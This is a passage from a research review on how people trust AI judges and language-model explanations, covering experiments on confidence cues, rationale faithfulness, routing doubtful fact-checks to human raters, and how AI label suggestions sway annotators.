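The evidence on correcting mistakes is also weaker than the percentages suggest. Each group saw 80 wrong answers in total. The group given the AI's explanations corrected 38, and the group given no explanation corrected 22. The paper prints identical test results for overall accuracy and for correcting mistakes, probably because of a copying error, so it is hard to know how strong the result on correcting mistakes is.

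The explanations may have succeeded largely because the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer option in one or two sentences. Even when it chose the wrong option, its explanation could therefore contain a useful remark about the right one. An explanation that only supports the AI's choice would give people less help in rejecting it.

Cohen and colleagues got different results with visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle, saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, with a chance to change their answer at each step. After they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their confidence in their own answers barely changed (3.66 to 3.61 out of 5). The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81, while their accuracy stayed about the same (48.8%).

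In a larger puzzle experiment, 80 people saw an AI's answers in one of four displays. The display with probabilities had the highest trust rating (4.54) and accuracy (60.5%), although accuracy did not differ significantly between displays. Explanations written by a language model had the second-highest trust rating (3.95), even though people who saw them corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate of any display.

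### Ratings that followed expectations

People may also rate an AI system partly by what they have heard about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six language models from the GPT and Claude families. Each person first read a page describing a model. A third read about the model they would use ("matched"), a third about a better one ("oversold") and a third about a worse one ("undersold"). Everyone then used their model to produce an image, a job-application message and some humorous acronyms.

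Before use, the oversold group rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and the undersold group rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after use but did not close, even though two-thirds of the oversold group were using the worst model in its family and two-thirds of the undersold group were using the best. The groups were unbalanced in this way because no one can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst.

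The researchers then examined what correlated with changes in each person's ratings of the model on two scales, one for usefulness and ease of use and one for intelligence. The quality of people's work had almost no correlation with the change on either scale (−0.01 and 0.11, respectively). The change correlated much more strongly with whether people said the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and with how much more capable they felt at the tasks afterwards (0.47 and 0.36).

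The title is somewhat stronger than this analysis supports. These correlations concern changes in ratings, not the ratings themselves. Someone who expected an excellent model and got one has no reason to change their rating. It is also unsurprising that people who say a model exceeded their expectations then raise their rating of it.

The measure of quality was also noisy. An AI judge, GPT-5, scored the work, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. The scores did carry some information, since they were higher for people using better models. But noise like this tends to hide real relationships, so the true link between quality and changes in ratings may be stronger than the study found.

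Participants also rated a model's general usefulness and intelligence, not whether a particular output was correct. The study is therefore more relevant to satisfaction surveys about AI judges than to people's confidence in single verdicts. In such a survey, users might rate a judge higher if their employer had praised it than if they had heard nothing about it.

### Trust in skin-lesion advice

In the preregistered study *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK each assessed 15 outputs from an AI system that examines photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. Each output included a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the pixels that had influenced it. For each output, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they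 thought it was. They didn't make diagnoses themselves, so the study can show whether ratings follow the AI's performance, but not whether ratings predict the user's performance.

The three ratings were strongly correlated, at between 0.87 and 0.93, and trust averaged 70 while estimated accuracy averaged 72. People seem to answer a question about trusting a prediction much as they answer one about its accuracy, although giving all three ratings together probably made their answers more alike.

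The researchers also varied what people learned about the system beforehand. One group saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's prediction even though the lesion was the same. Their trust averaged about 73, compared with 67 in the group that received the least information, although a designer might expect a warning about a real weakness to lower trust. This group had also seen examples of the system's output, which may have contributed to the higher trust.

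Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in participants' trust, and about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and measures of the AI's performance. Ventura and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people noticed how well the AI was doing, but the gap would differ between sets even if nobody noticed. If everyone rated their trust at 70, their ratings would be 10 points too high on a set where the AI was right 60% of the time and 5 points too low on one where it was right 75% of the time. The 6.4% is better evidence that people responded to what they saw, but it is small, and it doesn't show that they gave higher ratings to the sets on which the AI did better.

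The researchers predicted that calibration would improve over the 15 cases but found no evidence that it did. This is weak evidence against learning, because their statistical models of case-by-case calibration gave unreliable results.

### Why trust ratings sometimes match performance

Trust and performance may rise together when an explanation contains information that people can recognise as useful. The comments on every LSAT option gave students arguments they could check against the question. People with less knowledge may benefit from an explanation without noticing how good it is. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught chess tactics to online workers. After a wrong move in practice, one group read useful explanations, such as that the right move attacked two pieces at once, while another read empty ones, such as that the right move was the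 most advantageous. The first group scored higher on later puzzles (0.129 against 0.102 on a measure of speed and accuracy, p = 0.02), but the groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or how well they thought the AI explained its moves.

The chess result is tentative. The researchers discarded 44% of the test attempts as incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes, and about 30 people per group is too few to show that the ratings were equal. The useful explanations also did not improve scores significantly compared with no explanation. Still, novices' difficulty in recognising a good explanation is relevant to AI judges, because people often consult a judge about subjects they don't know well.

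The effect of a more trusted display also depends on whether people start out following the AI too little or too much. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw only the AI's answers did not follow 37.5% of the correct ones, so a display that made them more willing to accept those answers could raise accuracy a lot. Adding the AI's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points, 16 from following more correct answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. In the nutrition experiment, people agreed with about four in five correct answers whichever explanation they saw, so the more trusted format could add little, and most of the extra agreement was with wrong answers.

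Morabito and colleagues point to another difference between tasks. When people decide whether to accept advice, their trust affects whether the final answer is right. When a model writes a message or draws a picture, it produces most of the output whether or not the user trusts it, so trust and quality can vary separately. Using a judge's verdict is closer to taking advice, so a change in trust is more likely to affect the result, for better or worse depending on whether the verdict is correct.

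Ratings can even reflect an adviser's accuracy better than behaviour does. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), ratings of advisers mostly followed how much people relied on them. But when participants got no feedback, their reliance did not depend on how good the adviser was, while their ratings still did to some extent. The wording of the question also mattered. In an experiment that included human advisers, participants' estimates of how often these advisers made mistakes followed the advisers' actual records, but their ratings of the advisers' reliability did not, and neither did how much they relied on them.

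## What users take as signs that a verdict is correct

People who use an AI judge seldom know how accurate it is or whether a given verdict is correct. They have to guess from cues such as how long the rationale is, how certain it sounds and whether it cites a source. A cue helps only if it is stronger for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. Most experiments on these cues used language models that answered questions, so they are indirect evidence about AI judges. They are still relevant because users face much the same task in both cases, which is to read fluent text and decide whether its conclusion is right.

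### When a cue helps

Suppose a fact-checking judge is right about 80% of claims, so the odds that any one verdict is correct are 4 to 1. An editor who notices a cue should adjust those odds by how much more common the cue is among correct verdicts:

odds after the cue = odds before × (share of correct verdicts with the cue / share of wrong verdicts with the cue)

If 90% of correct verdicts and 90% of wrong ones come with a confident, well-organised rationale, a user learns nothing from seeing one. If 60% of correct verdicts cite a source that supports them and only 20% of wrong ones do, such a source is three times as common among correct verdicts. For a user who starts with odds of 4 to 1 (80%) that a verdict is correct, finding one raises the odds to 12 to 1 (92%), and not finding one lowers them to 2 to 1 (67%).

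Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, varied how informative an AI's confidence was. They showed 110 people short animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was most common. People answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, and could then change their answers. Each person worked with one of five AIs. The AUC in the table measures how well each AI's confidence separated its correct answers from its wrong ones.

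| AI's accuracy | AUC of AI's confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than three more accurate AIs whose confidence was less informative. If an AI's confidence perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, a person could copy the confident answers and use their own judgement for the rest. With an AI that is right 66% of the time and a person who is right 53% of the time, this would give 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.53, or about 84%. People's accuracy rose most of the way to that level. But they saw the correct answer after each of 100 rounds, so they could learn how well the AI's confidence predicted whether it was right. Users of AI judges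 rarely get that feedback.

### Confidence in a language model's answers

Users of language models often get prose without a confidence figure. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much people can tell from that prose in a 2024 study, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). They tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, models from 2022 to 2024 that are far behind current ones.

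In the first round, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. For comparison, the researchers calculated the model's own confidence from its word probabilities. For GPT-4o mini, they did this by asking the model whether its answer was true or false, so it acted as an AI judge of that answer. Participants never saw the result.

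| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: people, usual explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

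Steyvers and colleagues measured two differences between people and the model. The calibration gap is the difference in their calibration error, and the discrimination gap is the difference in their AUC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, people's calibration was much worse than the model's, mostly because people were overconfident. With GPT-4o mini, the calibration gap was only 0.024, but people were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they had more confidence in the correct answer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who thought they knew a subject well were not significantly better at this.

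People are more likely than a model to give two answers exactly the same probability. If the researchers gave such ties no credit, as in their printed formula, the study may slightly understate people's skill.

The models' probabilities still contained information about likely mistakes that was missing from their explanations. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, developers train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so the training may make explanations too convincing. Second, a model that has already written its answer may produce whatever text best fits that answer. If so, a judge that gives its verdict before its rationale would tend to write a confident rationale even when the verdict is wrong.

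### The effect of length

In a second round, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. The briefest kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", about nine words in all.

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in bare statements. The extra text did not help them spot mistakes. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference.

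Both figures are lower than in the first round, probably because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to whether the answer was right. People were much more confident in answers that came with "I am sure" than in those with "I am not sure".

Expanding an AI judge's rationale from a sentence to a paragraph may raise users' trust in wrong verdicts as well as correct ones, without changing the judge's accuracy.

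### Wording that matches the model's confidence

An explanation's wording becomes informative if it reflects the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with their existing ratings. For GPT-3.5, they kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence: unsure at 65% or lower, somewhat sure between 65% and 75%, and sure above that. In these ratings, people's AUC rose from 0.589 with the usual explanations to 0.694, and their calibration error fell from 0.264 to 0.150. Both measures also improved for the other two models.

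These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203, both still better than with the usual explanations. No participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence. The unsure explanations also differed in content as well as tone, because the researchers had asked the models to explain why they were unsure. One of GPT-3.5's explanations ended by naming a different answer as the correct one. But the improvements were similar when another 81 people read explanations that the models had only rewritten to sound more or less sure.

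Matched wording did not improve people's answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people also had to choose an option, and they seldom knew enough to find the right one when they doubted the model's. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Doubt could be more useful with an AI judge, because an editor who is unsure of a verdict can look the claim up, and if the only possible verdicts are "true" and "false", rejecting one leaves only the other. But this depends on the judge's confidence being lower when its verdict is more likely to be wrong. If a judge were overconfident and its wording matched its confidence, many of its wrong verdicts would sound certain.

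### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Participants had help from "Theta", a fictional AI whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Theta was right half the time.

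| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Three sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised agreement with correct answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by almost 5, with no sign that they helped anyone catch a mistake. A rough calculation suggests that the rise for wrong answers alone could be due to chance, so the evidence that explanations made people accept more mistakes is weaker than the evidence that they made people accept more correct answers.

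People also rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7. When responses cited no sources, adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for correct answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones, so people found the explanations about equally good in both cases. Fewer people wanted to ask a follow-up question after reading an explanation (about 28%) than after seeing only the answer (71% for correct answers and 65% for wrong ones).

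Sources were a better cue. When there was no explanation, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with correct ones by 6. The researchers had checked that the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the pages would often have contradicted a wrong answer. Yet 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% if they didn't, though people who open links may be more careful in general. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, which would be a poor reason to believe a judge that cites irrelevant pages.

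Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. No explanation for a correct answer contained a contradiction, so in this experiment a contradiction was a reliable sign that the answer was wrong. People still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83% when it did not. The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so other differences between the questions may explain the gap.

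Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Some became more confident after it gave the same answer several times, although consistency is a weak sign of correctness.

### Uncertainty about the whole answer or its parts

A single confidence figure doesn't show which part of an answer is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether more detailed figures help. Its 192 participants saw eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty figures. The others saw a figure for the whole answer, for each reasoning step, or for each word. Everyone could open links or search the web.

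| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when AI was correct | Agreed when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Single words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Marking doubtful words made people agree with the AI about 6 points more often, whether it was right or wrong. Figures for the whole answer or for its steps made people less confident in their own answers but no better at rejecting the AI's mistakes.

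People who saw figures for each reasoning step also checked less. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without figures. They opened fewer links too, although the paper gives conflicting numbers for this. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking. One participant explained that the AI had already summarised the key information.

The figures may have been poor cues. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to reflect how models really behave, including their overconfidence, so they did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates. A model may also give a word a low probability only because several synonyms would fit equally well, so a highlighted word needn't mark a doubtful fact. The three displays differed in method and appearance (a bar, a diagram and a heat map), so the level of detail may not explain all the differences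 between groups.

A judge that splits a sentence into claims, like the one Jain and colleagues built, could show its confidence in each claim. On this evidence, showing confidence alone would probably not help users catch more wrong verdicts.

### Whether rationales are faithful

Length and a confident tone could make an AI judge's rationale persuasive, as with other explanations written by language models. Users may also assume that the rationale describes how the judge reached its verdict. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it does.

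Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers have seldom checked whether a judge's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the judge reached its verdict. Several studies found that judges agree more closely with human raters when they write out their reasoning, and presented the reasoning as a way to make judges more transparent. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, none of these studies tested whether the reasoning was faithful. Some didn't evaluate it at all, and others measured only whether it was coherent or stable. Such tests show that the output looks plausible, which the paper calls face validity, but language models' outputs often look plausible when they are wrong. The paper is a position paper that draws on a selection of well-known work, so it doesn't show how many rationales are unfaithful.

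People may not be able to recognise an explanation that is faithful to how an AI reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Some people saw the reasoning R1 wrote before answering, and others saw a defence of the answer that a different model wrote afterwards. People found the defence helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, but R1's own reasoning in only 56.5%. R1's reasoning may not be fully faithful either, but the model that wrote the defence played no part in producing the answer.

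Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models judge pairs of summaries that paraphrased each other. They changed only the labels stating whether a language model or an older kind of program had written each summary. They report that the judges' rationales changed substantially with the labels, even when the verdict stayed the same, which suggests that the rationales did not depend on the texts alone.

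The size of the effect is hard to interpret. The average change of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, seems too high for the measure the paper defines, because it would mean the old and new rationales had almost opposite meanings. Two different rationales can both be partly true, and a harmless change to the instructions might also have caused some rewriting. The judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so stronger judges may behave differently.

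As a remedy, Tapwal and colleagues had the judge first write notes with quotations, then score using only those notes. When they showed false labels and then corrected them, judges with ordinary instructions changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for judges that wrote notes first. Much of this stability probably came from the note-writing judges declaring ties. Without labels, they called 82% to 94% of the pairs equal, which was the right verdict for paraphrases, while judges with ordinary instructions almost never did.

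An explanation can be faithful to a judge's behaviour but still hard for people to follow. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) describes a method that summarises a judge's general behaviour as a set of rules, and tests it on a judge of harmful content. The rules were highly faithful, and people found them significantly more useful than those from a simpler method. But people struggled to comprehend the rules, and their understanding of the judge improved only marginally.

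### When a rationale exposes a mistake

A rationale can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the AI reached its verdict. If it contains a wrong date, an editor can look up the date and find the mistake, whether or not the date influenced the verdict. The LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues is consistent with this account. Its explanations commented on every answer option, and people corrected more of the AI's mistakes.

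Reading a judge's rationale can help users tell correct verdicts from wrong ones if wrong verdicts come with flaws that correct ones lack, and if users have the knowledge or sources to find those flaws and take the trouble to look. Otherwise, a rationale mainly makes a verdict longer and more assured, which can raise trust whether or not the verdict is correct. Some mistakes also leave no flaws to find. For example, a judge may prefer an answer because it is longer but write in its rationale that the answer is accurate. Every statement in that rationale may be true, and users could detect the bias from it only if it gave the judge's actual reason.

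Developers could also ask for arguments against a verdict, so that a reader who can't check the facts sees what might be wrong. Palod and colleagues tried this with exam answers that most participants couldn't verify. Half the answers were wrong, and each group had 25 people.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
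| Arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Showing arguments on both sides was the only display that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of correct ones. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so gaps of 7 points could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures don't fully support this, since R1's reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged.

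Persuasive rationales can mislead researchers as well as users. For *Machine Bullshit* (2025), 300 people read an AI judge's assessments and reasoning and indicated whether they agreed. Agreement was strong, but the paper acknowledges that seeing the reasoning probably influenced them. Such agreement is weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because people may have accepted its mistakes too.

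## What human raters do when shown an AI judge's verdict

The most direct evidence about AI judges comes from experiments in which people rate something while seeing a judge's verdict. Jain and colleagues ran a detailed series of these with their fact-checking judge and compared every rating with a gold label. Other researchers have tested what happens when people review a model's labels, and how that affects the labels developers later use to score the model.

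### A judge that beats individual raters

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters with special training in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the gold label. The judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on fact-checks written by people. It ran 50 times on each sentence, and on average about 33 runs passed the format check. The judge's confidence was the share of those runs that agreed with its verdict, which was always between 0.5 and 1 because there were only two possible verdicts.

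For comparison, 475 people from Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, checked the same sentences without the judge. They could search the web but had no special training. The judge was right about 87.7% of the sentences and individual raters about 75.1%. Five or six people rated each sentence, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote, which is still below the judge. The scoring was a little harsh on people because it counted "can't confidently assess" as a mistake.

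### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

An AI judge that is more accurate than people on average can still be less accurate on some items. Jain and colleagues looked for those items by accepting the judge's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise using the majority vote of the human raters. They used the human vote for 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On those sentences, the judge was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time (p = 0.006).

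People did better than the judge on the sentences where it had low confidence because these were hard for the judge, but only some were equally hard for people. The published figures imply that the judge classified about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences correctly, so its accuracy was more than 30 points lower on the low-confidence ones. By the same calculation, the human majority's accuracy fell only from about 82% to 71%.

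People got about 30 more of the 280 sentences right than the judge did, which raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3% (p = 0.012). Even perfect raters would have raised it to only about 93.5%, because the judge was also wrong on roughly 125 sentences for which its confidence was above 0.62, and nobody reviews those under the rule.

The researchers chose a threshold of 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. A range of other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the judge alone, which suggests that the gain doesn't depend on using exactly 0.62.

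### Ten displays of the same fact-check

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the judge could help people with the sentences it was least sure of, even though the raters were more accurate than the judge on those sentences. They compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, one saw the judge's web search results, and one saw those results and the passages the judge had quoted as evidence. Six groups saw some combination of the judge's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Everyone who saw the judge's work also saw warnings that it could be misleading.

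The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences, overall and split by whether the judge's verdict was right. The 45% figure is calculated from the other two in its row.

| Shown to raters | All 280 sentences | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
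| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | no significant change | 84% | significantly worse |
| Two opposed cases | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

Raters who saw the judge's reasoning and verdict scored about 15 points higher when the judge was right and about 16 points lower when it was wrong. The judge was wrong on 40% of these sentences, so the losses cancelled most of the gains. A verdict with a confidence figure but no reasoning also helped raters when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong (p = 0.042).

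Showing raters a verdict alone did no statistically significant harm, nor did showing them reasoning without a verdict. Jain and colleagues conclude that people tend to over-rely on a verdict when it is accompanied by something else, such as reasoning or confidence. But the evidence that a verdict alone is safer is weak. In at least one of the displays that did no significant harm, the estimated harm was almost as large as for the verdict with confidence (0.343 against 0.356 in log-odds) and narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance.

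Only the display of search results with quoted evidence significantly raised raters' accuracy overall (p = 0.023). It raised accuracy when the judge was right and did not lower it when the judge was wrong. This is probably because a quotation can be sound even when the judge draws the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who don't see that conclusion have to draw their own.

This finding also needs some caution because the researchers compared each of nine displays against no help. Even if none of the nine had any effect, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one would produce a p-value that low. Accuracy with the evidence was also not significantly higher than with six of the other eight displays.

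The best display probably depends on which sentences raters see. If the rates in the table held for other sentences, raters would do better with the reasoning and verdict than with evidence alone when the judge was right more than about 74% of the time. Showing evidence alone suits the routing rule because the rule selects sentences the judge often gets wrong.

The two opposed cases may have failed because they were too much to read. They were twice as long as the next longest display, and the team had not trained the judge to argue for both sides. Whether the judge was right or wrong, people who saw the cases did about as well as people without help, so they may have ignored what they were shown.

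Raters took longer per sentence with every form of help than without it, and longest with search results alone. Paying more for accuracy didn't eliminate over-reliance on the judge. In a further test, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of raters who reached 80% accuracy. Raters who saw the judge's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the judge was wrong.

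### Practised raters

To find out what evidence would add to the routing rule, Jain and colleagues collected about six ratings per sentence from 264 people who saw the quoted evidence and the search results. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unaided majority in the first experiment. Accuracy on the whole set rose from 89.3% to 91.3% (p = 0.001).

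Practice probably explains part of this rise, since the researchers had opened the new round to everyone who took part earlier. In a later wave with about 470 people per group, unaided individuals got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first experiment. On the doubtful sentences they were right 74.1% of the time, close to the 75.1% that individuals reached with evidence in the previous round.

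In this later wave, showing raters evidence did not significantly help. The routing rule reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters shown evidence, but only 88.9% with raters shown the judge's full output, including its verdict and confidence. On the doubtful sentences, raters shown the full output scored 70.0%, compared with 74.1% for unaided raters (p = 0.004).

Practised raters had more to lose, perhaps because someone who copied every verdict on these sentences would be right just 60.5% of the time. The better people become on their own, the more accuracy they lose by moving towards the judge. A display that helps new raters may therefore harm the same people a few weeks later, which is why Jain and colleagues call the benefit of combining people with AI a moving target.

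### Trust and the use of evidence

The DeepMind experiments measured reliance, not stated trust. Raters reported how confident they were in their own answers and how helpful they found the judge's output, but the researchers didn't ask them how likely the judge was to be right, and left the confidence ratings out of the analysis. The results therefore show that people followed wrong verdicts, but not whether they believed them. People probably didn't follow the verdicts just to save effort, because those who saw them spent more time on each sentence than those who didn't.

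Warren and colleagues recorded both trust and behaviour when they asked 208 people whether to use a judge's fact-check or do more research. People used the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was correct and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. Their sensitivity was about 1.0, far above the 0.04 for unexplained advice in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. This may be partly because participants could open the evidence in the same window. Only three people never looked at it, and 64% opened both documents for every claim.

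People who trusted the judge more said they used the evidence less often (r = −0.29) and the judge's explanations more often (r = 0.26). Explanations seemed to replace some checking. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how often they used wrong verdicts.

The judge's stated certainty misled people. Warren and colleagues chose the eight claims so that high certainty was as common among wrong verdicts as among correct ones, which made certainty useless as a guide to accuracy. People still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts, compared with 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

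Evidence can save people time when it comes from documents they would otherwise have to search. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an AI judge that checks debt-collection cases in which the defendant never responded. The case files average 55 pages. For each of seven legal requirements, such as proof of who owns the debt, the judge marks whether the case meets it and highlights the relevant quotations or tables in the original files.

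The 66 law students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement with the judge than without it. The gains were largest for requirements that took a lot of searching, with up to 62% fewer errors and 34% less time. The students saw verdicts together with evidence, and their improvement is compatible with the DeepMind results. Jain and colleagues had deliberately selected sentences on which their judge was often wrong, while Worledge and colleagues used ordinary court cases.

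### Suggested labels on a subjective task

Many AI judges label text on questions with no checkable answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on how a model's suggestions affect people doing this work. The 410 participants made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main task, they read excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as the influence of family and friends on a health decision. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

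Some participants worked unaided. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either in a line of text, with or without a disclosure that they came from AI, or as highlighted options on the form. Another group saw suggestions from an open model, Llama 3.1 70B.

The suggestions did not make people faster. Unaided participants spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 66 to 79 seconds for those with GPT-4's suggestions and 91 seconds for those with Llama's. Some of the extra time went to answering an added question about the quality of the suggestions, so the suggestions themselves may not have slowed people down.

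People who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, with small to medium effects. There was no sign that they actually understood it better. Everyone answered two test questions, and the overall failure rate was 11.6%, with no significant difference between the groups. But the researchers had chosen excerpts on which nearly everyone agreed, so these questions could detect carelessness but probably not a subtler change in understanding.

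When annotators saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, the share of those themes that a majority of annotators chose rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted GPT-4's themes.

Seeing an AI's suggestions can change annotators' labels enough to alter a study's conclusions. Unaided annotators found only four excerpts in which someone had based a vaccination decision on data, making this the rarest of the three personal motives on the list. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text found 19, and the motive tied for second place. A health department using the assisted labels might put far more effort into publishing statistics than the unaided labels would justify.

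Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of labels to score the models. Their measure, F1, combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct labels that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when scored against unaided labels and 0.79 when scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. On one theme, health education and support, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. The models' output was identical in both comparisons, and only the human labels differed.

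Some of the rise could be a real improvement in the labels, because a suggestion can draw attention to something a tired annotator missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels characteristics of speakers, a model correctly connected the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" with vegetarianism, a link that human annotators had missed. The unaided annotators in the New York task also agreed with one another only weakly to moderately, so their majority vote was an imperfect standard.

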